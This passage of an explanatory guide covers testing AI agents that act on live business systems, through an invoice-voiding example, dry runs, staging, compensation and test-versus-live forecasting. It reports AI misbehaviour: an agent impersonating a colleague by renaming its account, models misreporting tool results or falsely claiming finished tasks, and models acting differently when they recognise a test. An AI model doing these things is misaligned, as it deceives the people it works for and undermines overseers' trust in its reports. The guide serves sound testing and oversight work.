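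the changes that are neither expected nor present in the idle copy.

Diffy, a tool for finding bugs in new releases, is an early version of this idea. It sends each request to three running instances of a service: the candidate, which runs the new code, and the primary and secondary, which both run the old code. Differences between the candidate and the primary may be bugs, but any between the primary and the secondary must be noise, such as timestamps or random values, because their code is identical. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) presents the tool's method of removing noise as novel.

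One comparison isn't always enough. Suppose a reply contains a random true-or-false value. The two old versions agree on it half the time, and the new version differs from them in half of those cases, so a quarter of requests would raise a false alarm. Diffy therefore counts disagreements over many requests and ignores a difference if the old versions disagree with each other about as often as the new version disagrees with the primary.

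The same arithmetic applies to an idle copy. If a background job runs in half of all runs, the chance that it appears in the agent's copy but in none of k idle copies is

0.5 × 0.5ᵏ,

or 25% with one idle copy and about 6% with three. A tester who repeats the rehearsal anyway can count how often each change appears. A change that occurs in all ten agent runs and in no idle run almost certainly comes from the agent.

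Diffy's approach has lasted. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* says that Diffy's original author maintains a version called Opendiffy and that Airbnb uses Diffy in production. According to a QCon SF talk description, a Netflix framework replays pairs of identical requests to two versions of a service and filters out noise in the differences. These tools compare replies to identical requests, but a rehearsal compares the states of a busy copy and an idle one. The tester therefore has to adapt the method in two ways.

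When testers subtract the changes in an idle copy, where the agent did nothing, from those in the agent's copy, they should count identical changes. Suppose a nightly job sends a customer one reminder in each copy, and the agent sends the same reminder again. Removing every change that matches one in the idle copy would hide both reminders in the agent's copy. Removing only as many as the idle copy contains, in this case one, leaves the duplicate visible.

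Comparing the copies in the other direction can also reveal side effects, because a change that appears only in the idle copy is one the agent prevented. For example, if the agent accidentally switches off a backup job, the diff of its copy may show one altered setting, while the idle copy contains a backup that the agent's copy lacks.

### The invoice agent's 57 changes

Suppose the company's accounting vendor offers a sandbox that copies the live account's rules, and the tester can read all the sandbox's records. A test mailbox replaces the real one. The tester starts two copies of both the sandbox and the mailbox, runs the agent on one pair overnight and leaves the other pair idle. The tester counts each changed record once, however many of its fields changed. Assume that the duplicate invoices have no credits or usage records attached and that the tester compares the customer database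 separately.

The diff from the agent's copies contains 57 changes: 29 added records, 28 modified ones and none deleted.

| Records | Change | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoices | Modified: now void | 12 | Expected |
| Sent messages | Added: reminders | 28 | Expected |
| Other invoices | Modified: now overdue | 8 | Also in the idle copy |
| Exchange rates | Modified | 5 | Also in the idle copy |
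| Reports | Added: daily summary | 1 | Also in the idle copy |
| Customer accounts | Modified: now on hold | 3 | None |

The 40 expected changes are exactly those the company asked for, so the run would pass a goal check. Another 14 changes also appear in the idle copy, so they can't be attributed to the agent. The remaining changes put three customer accounts on hold, which prevents those customers from placing new orders.

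The agent's calls don't explain the holds. The agent never touched the accounts, and the responses to all 12 voids accurately reported success. The tester notices that each of the three customers had at least two duplicates, while the others had one. To test this pattern, the tester restores the snapshot and voids a single duplicate for one of the three customers. The account goes on hold only after the tester voids a second. An administrator finds the cause, a fraud control that suspends any account with two or more voids on the same day.

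Spreading the voids over several days would avoid the holds but also evade a control the company presumably wants. A better plan is to have a manager approve the voids beforehand and release the accounts right afterwards. The tester can then add the three holds and their release to the expected changes and run the rehearsal again.

The idle copy also has late fees on two of the duplicate invoices. The agent's copy lacks these fees because the agent voided both invoices before the fees fell due. The tester can record this as a welcome effect.

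The diff would have missed the holds on a sandbox without the company's own rules or a replica without the fraud control. It would have contained 54 changes, all of them explained. A second snapshot taken five minutes after the last reminder could also have missed the holds if the fraud control ran only at night.

### Several acceptable outcomes

The tester in this example knew which 12 invoices to void, but often more than one answer is right. If a customer received two identical invoices for the same order, the agent may void either. An assertion can allow for this by requiring exactly one void invoice with that order number. Comparing the result with a single expected database would reject correct runs in which the agent voided the other invoice.

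Other choices depend on policy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that three outsiders judged a sample of writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no majority on some others. They also agreed that the agent should have asked for clarification in only 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous. If staff disagree about whether an agent may add a note to a related support ticket, the company has to settle the question before it can count the diff as a pass or a failure.

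Someone other than the agent should write the list of expected changes before the run. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that derives the list from its own calls is only confirming its own work. Copying the list from an earlier successful run is quicker but carries a similar risk, because any side effect nobody noticed in that run becomes an expected change.

### Services that hide part of their state

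Testers can snapshot every table of a replica or of a database they manage, but a vendor's API usually returns only certain records. If they list all invoices, customers and payments before and after the run, the diff will still miss changes to any field the API doesn't return. Reading the records also takes time, and some may change between the first page of results and the last.

An incomplete diff can hide a side effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues left an unwanted write out of the evidence they gave EffectMatch. EffectMatch then accepted the incorrect result in all 20 runs, although it had rejected the result in all 20 runs with complete evidence.

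Each run gets one of three verdicts. It is exact if the evidence is complete and matches the expected changes, diverged if the evidence is complete but doesn't match them, and indeterminate if nobody can establish that the evidence is complete. To reach either of the first two verdicts, the tester has to state in advance which records and channels the comparison covers.

In their test on GitHub, they read back an issue's title, text, status, labels and assignees after each change to it. (An issue is a note about a bug or task.) The comparison detected every altered title, but a match showed only that those five fields were correct at that moment. The comparison would have missed a stray comment or an email to the issue's followers. Similarly, if the accounting vendor doesn't let the tester read whether an account is on hold, the verdict on the invoice run should be indeterminate, even if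 the diff contains no unexplained change.

### Messages that leave the service

Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications that a service sends on its own, but they count messages that the agent itself posts in Slack. Ignoring these notifications suits a benchmark that ranks models, because a notification the agent doesn't see normally can't influence what it does next. Even in such a benchmark, this assumption fails if the agent can read the mailbox where the notification arrives.

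For safety the assumption is wrong, because the people who receive a notification can see it. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorized writes (169 of 337) had an effect visible outside the organization, such as a stray reply to a customer. In one of its traps, the agent has to move a meeting to 11 o'clock when the guests include people from partner companies. Calendar services often let the caller choose whether to notify guests. Two agents could leave identical calendars even though only one had sent new invitations to outsiders, and a diff of the calendars wouldn't show this difference.

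The remedy is to make outgoing messages part of the state. The test environment sends every email, text message, webhook and payment instruction to a recorder instead of its destination. The recorder logs each one in a table called an outbox, including its channel, recipient, content and time and, if possible, the request or rule that caused it. The closed-world rule then applies to the outbox as it does to any other table, so every entry must be expected or also appear in the idle copy's outbox.

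Outgoing messages are harder to compare than records because an agent rarely words an email the same way twice. Code can check the recipient, invoice number, amount and number of messages exactly. A person can read the rest, which is manageable for 28 reminders. In *ClawsBench*, Li and colleagues likewise check sent emails and their recipients in the final database.

In the invoice example, the company expects 28 emails to customers, but the outbox contains 31. The fraud control sent the other three to notify customers that their accounts were on hold "pending investigation". A manager can release an account in a minute but can't unsend the email. The tester can now ask the administrator to suspend the notice during the clean-up, or call the three customers beforehand.

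An outbox records only what the copy tries to send. Many vendor sandboxes suppress automatic email, so the three notices would never reach the outbox, and its contents would match the plan. The tester should look up which notifications the live account sends for each change in the diff, including unexpected changes, and add them to the list by hand.

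## Alternatives that need no copy

State diffs and test outboxes require a copy for the agent to act on. Some services have no copy because the vendor offers no useful sandbox and nobody has built a replica. The company can still test much of the job on the live service by limiting what happens there. For example, it can do a dry run, which changes nothing, or a small live trial that voids a few real invoices. Methods closer to the real action generally reveal more, but a mistake can also do more damage.

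### Client-side dry runs

A dry run checks or previews a request without carrying it out. In a client-side dry run, the company's own software intercepts each write before it reaches the accounting service, logs it and returns a made-up success message.

tianpan.co calls this "mostly theater", because it shows only that the agent composed a request. The vendor might have rejected the request under a validation rule that an administrator added last quarter, or because the accounting period had closed. That verdict is a little harsh for the invoice job, where the requests contain most of the agent's decisions. If the agent reads live records and the company intercepts only its writes, the log shows whether the agent chose the right 12 invoices and addressed the 28 reminders correctly. The log can't show whether a void would succeed or what else it would change. As with any made-up reply, the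 false success messages can also mislead the agent in its later steps.

### Server-side dry runs

In a server-side dry run, the service receives the request and runs its own checks but stores nothing. For example, in the container manager Kubernetes, a request to change something normally passes through admission controllers, programs that can alter or reject it, and then through further validation. If the caller adds the parameter "dryRun=All", Kubernetes runs every stage except storage. It returns either the object it would have stored or the error the real request would have caused.

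Code that customers have added makes this harder. A company can have Kubernetes send each request to the company's own programs, called admission webhooks. One of these might add every new service to an inventory kept elsewhere. Kubernetes can't prevent that by skipping its own storage stage, so Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* requires each webhook to declare its side effects. "None" means that the webhook never has any, and "NoneOnDryRun" means that it suppresses them during a dry run. If a request would reach a webhook with neither declaration, the dry run fails. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, specifies a "Bad Request" error. An error is much better than a false "ok", because the tester learns that no preview is available. But Kubernetes relies on the declaration, so if a developer wrongly declares "None", a dry run can still change the inventory.

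Several other details matter when an agent makes the requests:

- The parameter must have the value "All". A request with "dryRun" and no value allows side effects, so an agent that forgets the value may make the real change.
- A caller needs the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request. A key that can preview a deletion can therefore also delete.
- Names, identifiers, times and network addresses may differ in the real run. An agent shouldn't copy them from a dry run into later requests.

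The company can deal with the first two by keeping the key in a separate program that adds "dryRun=All" to every write, so the agent cannot leave it out.

Some business software has a similar option. AwardSpring's *Dry runs* describes one for a scholarship platform. A dry run there applies every validation rule and returns the reply the caller would have received, but writes nothing. If the invoice agent's accounting service had this option, a dry run could reveal a payment in progress, a missing reason code or a closed accounting period. It would miss anything that starts only after the service stores the change, such as a workflow or a webhook to the customer database.

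A series of dry runs has another weakness. In the live job, each void starts from the state that the previous one left behind, so the result of void number i is

f(rᵢ, Sᵢ₋₁, c).

Dry runs leave the state unchanged, so each one instead computes

f(rᵢ, S₀, c).

The fraud control in the previous section suspends a customer's account after two voids on the same day. No void takes place in a series of 12 dry runs, so even if the service included the fraud control in its checks, every request would look like the first void of the day.

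### Plans that someone can approve and then run

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates and changes servers and networks to match a set of configuration files. It can first produce a plan, a list of what it would create, change or delete. A user can save the plan for Terraform to carry out later. A plan that isn't saved, which HashiCorp calls speculative, is only a description. If the user applies changes without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new plan and prompts the user to approve it.

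Saving the plan is even more important with an agent, which may decide differently each time it runs. If a manager approves the log of a dry run and the company then runs the agent again, the second run may void an invoice that the manager never saw. The company should instead save the 40 proposed writes in a file, have the manager approve it, and let an ordinary program make the approved writes.

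Even a good plan can be incomplete or wrong. An example plan in HashiCorp's tutorial lists a new item's identifier as "known after apply", because the identifier doesn't exist until the item is created. A plan may also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* traces one such case to information that Terraform has to reread after changing something else. Until then, Terraform marks everything that uses the information as possibly changing, even though the information may turn out to be the same. Listing too many changes is safer than listing too few, but reviewers who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

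A saved plan can also become outdated, for instance if a customer pays between approval and execution. Kubernetes guards against this by giving each stored object a version. If an update names an old version, Kubernetes rejects it with a conflict error. If the accounting service had a similar feature, the program could refuse to void any invoice that had changed since the agent read it. Without one, the program should read each invoice again just before voiding it, which leaves only a brief gap in which the invoice could change.

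### Replaying recorded traffic

A recording proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and saves every request and reply. In later tests, it returns the saved reply when the agent makes the same request. According to tianpan.co, this makes tests cheap, repeatable and safe, and works with any model because the proxy handles only tool calls. Testers can also edit the recordings to include a rate-limit error or webhooks that arrive in the wrong order. The recordings contain customers' data, so the company has to remove personal details before using them.

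Replay fails once the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. Suppose the company recorded last month's clean-up and wants to test a new version of the agent on the same invoices. The new version lists the invoices and reads the duplicates, and these requests all match recorded ones. Then it looks up a customer's payment history, which the old version never did, so the proxy has no recorded reply to return. The proxy should stop the test there. A tool simulator could continue by using the recordings as examples, but it would invent the replies from then on.

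Matching can also be difficult when the agent makes the expected calls. The agent words its reminders differently each time, so an exact comparison would reject all 28. The tester can have the proxy compare only the recipient and the invoice number, but then a reminder with the wrong amount also gets the recorded "sent", so someone has to check the text separately. The right reply can also depend on the order of calls. Looking up invoice 1042 returns one reply before the agent voids it and another afterward. If the new agent looks it up twice before voiding it, a proxy that returns replies in their recorded order will show the invoice as void too early.

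Replay is therefore most useful for checking whether a new model or prompt has changed the agent's behaviour on an old job. The tester can examine the decision where the new version first departs from the recording. But last month's recording contains none of this month's 40 invoices. Recordings also go out of date, as replicas do, and tianpan.co recommends making new ones on a schedule. An irreversible write can't be recorded again until somebody next performs the action for real.

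### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent reads current live data and proposes actions, while a person or the old system does the work. The company then compares the agent's proposals with what was actually done. The agent needs only a read-only API key, so it can't change live data by mistake.

Suppose the agent proposes voiding 13 invoices, and an accounts clerk who hasn't seen the proposals voids 12. They agree on 11, so someone has to review the two that only the agent proposed voiding and the one that only the clerk voided. The agent isn't necessarily wrong about these, since the clerk may have overlooked a duplicate. They could also both be wrong about an invoice they agree on. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the clerk sees the agent's list first, because a busy clerk may just accept it.

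The agent's inputs are completely realistic in this test, including customers with similar names and an email from someone who paid yesterday, so shadow mode is good at finding errors of judgement. It doesn't show how the service would respond to the agent's own requests. But when the clerk takes an action the agent also proposed, the company can see the action's real side effects in the live account. If the clerk voids two duplicates for one customer and the account goes on hold, the company has discovered the fraud control without letting the agent act.

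In shadow mode, the agent has to read the records before the clerk changes them, or it will find the duplicates already void. It also can't see the results of its own proposals, so the comparison works best for decisions that don't depend on earlier writes. For example, if an agent would normally void an invoice, check the customer's new balance and then write a reminder, it can complete only the first step realistically.

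Shadow mode is also slow for rare actions. By the rule given earlier for replicas, the company would need about 300 proposed voids without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 12 voids a month, that would take 25 months. Running the agent on past months' invoices is faster, but it works only if the company can reconstruct what the records looked like before the clerk dealt with them.

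### Holding writes and messages for review

With staged effects, the agent's writes and messages are held until a person or a program has checked the whole set and released it. For example, the agent saves 28 emails in a drafts folder, and an employee reads and sends them.

Reviewing an agent's requested actions together can reveal mistakes that nobody would notice in a single request. If the agent asks to void invoice 1042 and also drafts a reminder to pay it, each action looks reasonable by itself, but the customer shouldn't receive a reminder for an invoice that the company is about to cancel. A reviewer can also notice that the full set contains 13 voids instead of 12.

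Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that stages the effects of agents' tool calls. It works as follows:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and links it to the agent's current task.
2. It lets reads through, and records which later steps use their results.
3. It applies changes to local files in a temporary version that only the agent can see.
4. It puts messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox, together with their destination and the information they came from.
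5. It checks all the pending changes against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policies. If necessary, it asks a person to approve a specific action.
6. It either applies the file changes and releases the messages, or discards them.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, writes a summary and prepares a Slack message for the on-call team. All three steps are normal, and a filter that searches the message for the key may miss it if the agent has rephrased or encoded it. Cordon's records connect the message to the logs, so Cordon can hold the message back.

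### What Cordon's tests showed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Existing defences, such as output filters and rules for individual tools, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 in time.

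This comparison favours Cordon because each workflow faced only one kind of existing defence, whereas a company could use several at once. The workflows also covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The perfect score shows that the mechanism works as intended, but not how many unforeseen harms it would stop.

Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, the customer-service test, agents succeeded on 90% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, they succeeded on every task either way. Cordon could also undo local changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. The same trials were run with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Its usual commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't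 continue correctly in any trial. A more thorough clean-up with Git let the agent continue correctly in 12 of the 15.

In the risky workflows, approving every held action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. There were 45 approvals for 45 tasks, so each approval added about six seconds. An employee who actually reads 28 reminders will need much longer.

Asking for approval less often would help. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a program that turns plain-language requests into computer commands. When the program reaches a call to an outside service, it postpones the call and everything that depends on the result, and continues with the rest. It asks the user for approval only when nothing else remains to be done. For one data-analysis script, this would reduce four approval requests to one. The invoice agent's voids and reminders mostly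 don't depend on each other, so a manager could review all 40 at once.

Cordon covers only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plugin with hidden side effects may escape its control. Staging also can't show how an outside service will react, because the service hasn't received the request yet. If the accounting service would refuse one of the voids, the company finds out only when it releases the staged actions. The three customers in the earlier example would still have their accounts put on hold.

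A job needs more than one batch if its later steps depend on replies to earlier ones. If each reminder must state the customer's balance after the voids, the agent can't write the reminders until the voids have gone through. The company can review and release the voids first, let the agent read the new balances and write the reminders, and then review those.

### Compensation and the saga pattern

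Some mistakes come to light only after an action has taken effect. Compensation is a later action meant to offset an earlier one that the company can't simply reverse. The idea comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into short steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step a compensating action C. If the job fails after k completed steps, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

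T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensation undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. To avoid charging the user for an incomplete trip, it has to cancel the hotel and then the flight.

A developer who knows the steps in advance can write this recovery procedure by hand. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so RAC builds the procedure from a log of the agent's actions. When a tool call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary. If that doesn't work, RAC uses a language model to find another tool that could do the same thing. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and reports this to the agent. For this it needs a list of which tool offsets which,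 such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and where to find details like the booking number. Developers can supply these pairs, or RAC can use a language model to infer them.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on three tasks with faults that the instructions didn't mention. They compared it with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written advice on recovery, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job and its compensations in advance. Each system tried each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

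| Fault | Ordinary agent | Agent with advice | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the best test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every system, including RAC, failed all three times. The samples are small, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before using it. Still, the results don't support the paper's claim that RAC ensures agents won't leave a system in an inconsistent state.

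On τ²-bench, a larger set of customer-service tasks, RAC raised the success rate for telecom tasks from 45% to 99%. SagaLLM did about as well, at 100%. An agent can also succeed on this test by correctly declining to act.

Compensation can cause trouble. In an additional run without limits on its planning, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on the task with permanent faults. Each would be a real cancellation in a live account, so a company should limit the number of compensating actions as strictly as the number of original ones.

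### Restoring the agent

Restoring an agent to an earlier point in its work doesn't undo what it has done in other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

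The researchers used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs, most of which involved answering questions. According to this analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the runs, while 56 failed because of a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring state could be enough in an even smaller share of failures for agents that send messages and change business records.

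A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made. Services often prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request. But an agent writes each request anew, so a key calculated from the text of a reminder will change if the wording changes. A key based on the job itself, such as "December reminder for invoice 1042", is safer.

### Actions with no true reversal

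If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing text, have no compensation. But sending an email has none either, so RAC would treat the 28 reminders as harmless, along with any void that the vendor doesn't let anyone reverse. The company should mark each tool without a compensation as either harmless or irreversible, and require approval for the irreversible ones.

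Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a more detailed scale with five levels:

- Another action reverses it exactly.
- It is reversible as long as a certain condition holds.
- Another action offsets it at a loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- It uses something up for good.
- It has an effect outside the system.

POLAR gives each action a score from 0 to 1, and the last two levels always score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. If π is the sequence of steps needed to undo it and φ(u) the score of step u, then

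φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π.

In its strictest form, POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.8. It would block an irreversible void and every reminder, which together make up the whole invoice job. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the rule improved average results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. On retail tasks, the score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores measure how well agents completed tasks, not how much harm the rule prevented. The scale seems more useful for deciding how carefully to review an action than for deciding whether to allow it.

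Offsetting an action often doesn't fully reverse it. If the agent voids a valid invoice, the company can issue a new one for the same amount, but it will have a different number, and the customer may already have recorded the cancellation. The company can apologize for a mistaken reminder, but the customer has already read it. A refund returns the money but not necessarily the fees, and the customer may have missed another payment in the meantime. Gyawali and colleagues point out that some cloud services might let a customer undo an action without refunding the payment.

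They propose that services state with each reply whether and until when the caller can undo the action. If the action affects several services with deadlines d₁, …, dₙ, the deadline for undoing everything is the earliest one:

D = min(d₁, …, dₙ).

For example, if the accounting service allowed 24 hours to reverse a void but the customer database allowed only one hour, a tester would have to check the results and find any mistake within an hour. This approach depends on vendors adding an undo feature, though, and some actions, such as voids in Stripe, currently have none.

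Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what it cost. The true share may be lower, because the survey deliberately searched for work on rollback. But most of the survey concerns agents' memory, so it doesn't show how many business services offer an undo.

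### Small live trials

The agent eventually has to act on the real service, and the company can start by allowing a few actions under strict limits. For tools that can't be tested in advance, tianpan.co recommends human approval, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. The program that holds the key to the live service should enforce these limits, because an agent may lose or ignore instructions in its prompt.

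For the invoice agent, the limits might be three voids a day, none above $500, and five reminders a day to addresses on a fixed list. The agent could then wrongly cancel at most $1,500 of invoices in a day. But a dollar limit doesn't cover every kind of harm, since one badly worded reminder can drive away a customer worth far more than $1,500.

The trial can start with a synthetic tenant or an invoice addressed to the company itself, then move on to a few customers whom staff know well. After each batch, the tester compares the live records with those from before the trial and waits for any nightly jobs to finish. Because colleagues are also changing records and there is no idle copy to compare with, the tester needs the audit log to find out who or what made each change.

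Success in a small trial is weak evidence. The earlier estimate of 3/n is too rough for so few actions, but the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate after n independent actions without an error is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If five actions all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and after 12 successes it could still be 22%. A small trial can also miss effects that depend on volume. Three voids for three different customers wouldn't set off the fraud control, and five reminders wouldn't reach a rate limit. The company should therefore include at least one customer with two duplicates, and have an administrator ready to release the account. It should raise the limits in several steps and check the results after each, because each increase allows a volume the agent hasn't been tested at.

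The table suggests a combination of methods for different kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Example | Before the live run | During and after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | List overdue invoices | Replay, or live use with a read-only key | Log what the agent reads |
| Write with an exact reversal | Change a customer's category | Server-side dry run, if available | Save the old value |
| Write that is reversible for a limited time | Cancel an order before it ships | Server-side dry run, then staging | Check the result before the deadline |
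| Write that the company can only offset | Charge a customer | Shadow mode, then staging | Cap the amount and prepare the refund |
| Irreversible write | Void an invoice | Shadow mode, then approval of a saved list | Recheck each record and start with a few |
| Message to an outsider | Send a reminder | Shadow mode, then drafts for a person to read | Limit the recipients and the number per day |
| Change to servers or networks | Delete a service | Server-side dry run or saved plan | Carry out only the approved changes |
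| Write whose reply decides the next step | Void an invoice, then state the new balance | Staging in several batches | Release one batch and read the results before preparing the next |

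## How well tests on a copy predict live behaviour

Suppose the invoice agent makes a mistake in 1% of runs on a copy but in 4% of live runs. Such a gap can have three causes:

- The copy responds differently from the live service, for instance by accepting a void that the live service would refuse.
- The test tasks differ from the real ones. The tester may have invented 40 tidy invoices, while the live account contains partial payments and misspelled names.
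- The agent recognises the test and acts more carefully than usual, or less.

Each cause of a mismatch between test and live behaviour needs its own remedy. A more accurate replica won't make up for tasks that are too easy, and harder tasks won't stop the agent from becoming cautious when it sees a customer called "Test Customer 1".

### OpenAI's forecasts

In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published a comparison of forecasts with live results. Before each release, they had the unreleased OpenAI model write the next response in old ChatGPT conversations, and a grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those responses. After the release, the grading model counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

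The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. As a baseline, the team used an existing OpenAI test made of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In only 13 comparable cases did the real rate change by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the baseline in 7 (54%). The simulation's lead is smaller when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 cases right against the baseline's 16.

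The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The table shows some of these rates for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
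| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for tool results was excellent. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and assuming no change from the previous model would have been much closer. Across all 20 categories, that assumption did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Testers should therefore check whether a forecast is more accurate than assuming no change.

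The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results. It analysed the other releases only in retrospect.

### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of the environment from that of the conversations. Write A for the rate when the new model continues old conversations in the test environment, B for the rate when it continues conversations from its own release there, and L for its live rate. Then

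A / L = (A / B) × (B / L).

The factor A / B shows the effect of different tasks, and B / L shows the effect of a different environment, including any clues that make the model recognise a test. Most of the largest errors came from B / L. If the environment had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software used in production, and has since fixed that difference.

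The two factors can also cancel. If A / B is 2 and B / L is one half, the forecast is exactly right even though the environment halves the rate.

The choice of tasks still affects how well tests predict live behaviour. When the team used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

These results come from graders judging single ChatGPT responses, and the main study left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The figures of 92% and "two to five" therefore don't apply to an agent that voids invoices. The tool-simulation experiment described earlier is closer to that case, but the team checked its simulated rates by rerunning a model it had already deployed.

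A tester can still apply the method by using real tasks, setting the forecasts in advance and measuring both factors. The warning about environments probably applies even more strongly to agents that write to services, because each reply from a service depends on stored records and affects the agent's next step.

### When the agent recognises a test

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. Most of the tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Simulated deployments were much closer to production, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on this and two other measures of test awareness.

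A detector looking for signs of a test may find more of them than an agent busy with a task would. A monitor that read the model's reasoning found explicit thoughts about being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of misbehaviour tests, compared with 0.018% in production.

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the agent does. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, looked for this effect in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other runs. The difference may have another cause, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one run, the model reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

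The size of the distortion depends on how often the agent is suspicious. If a share q of test runs arouse suspicion, and the failure rate is a in those runs and b in the rest, the measured rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose an agent shows a behaviour in 24% of runs when it suspects a test and 39% when it doesn't. If it never suspects a test in live use, its live rate is 39%. The rate measured on the copy would be about 38% if the agent suspected a test in 6% of runs there, but only 24% if it suspected one in every run.

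The tester can find out what reveals a test to the model by varying the task and the environment separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses tasks from the institute's work with the coding agent Claude Code for this purpose. It notes that models may be bound to recognise a test when the task is rare in real use. Clearing overdue invoices is ordinary work, so most clues would come from the copy, such as 40 invoices created in the same minute or a web address containing "sandbox". The tester can show a model transcripts from the copy and from shadow mode on the live account, ask it to tell them apart, and remove the clues it uses.

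### The same tasks on a copy and live

Four studies measured the gap more directly. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks on imitation phone apps and on a real phone. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated smart home with real lights and sensors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the customer-service agent and tasks of τ-bench but replaced its simulated customers with people.

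| Study | Tasks | Success on the copy or with simulated users | Success live or with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, before training | 59 phone tasks | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, after training | The same 59 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 240 trials with lights | 100% | 82.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 165 customer-service tasks | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | 18 retail tasks | 50% | 45.2% (US participants) |

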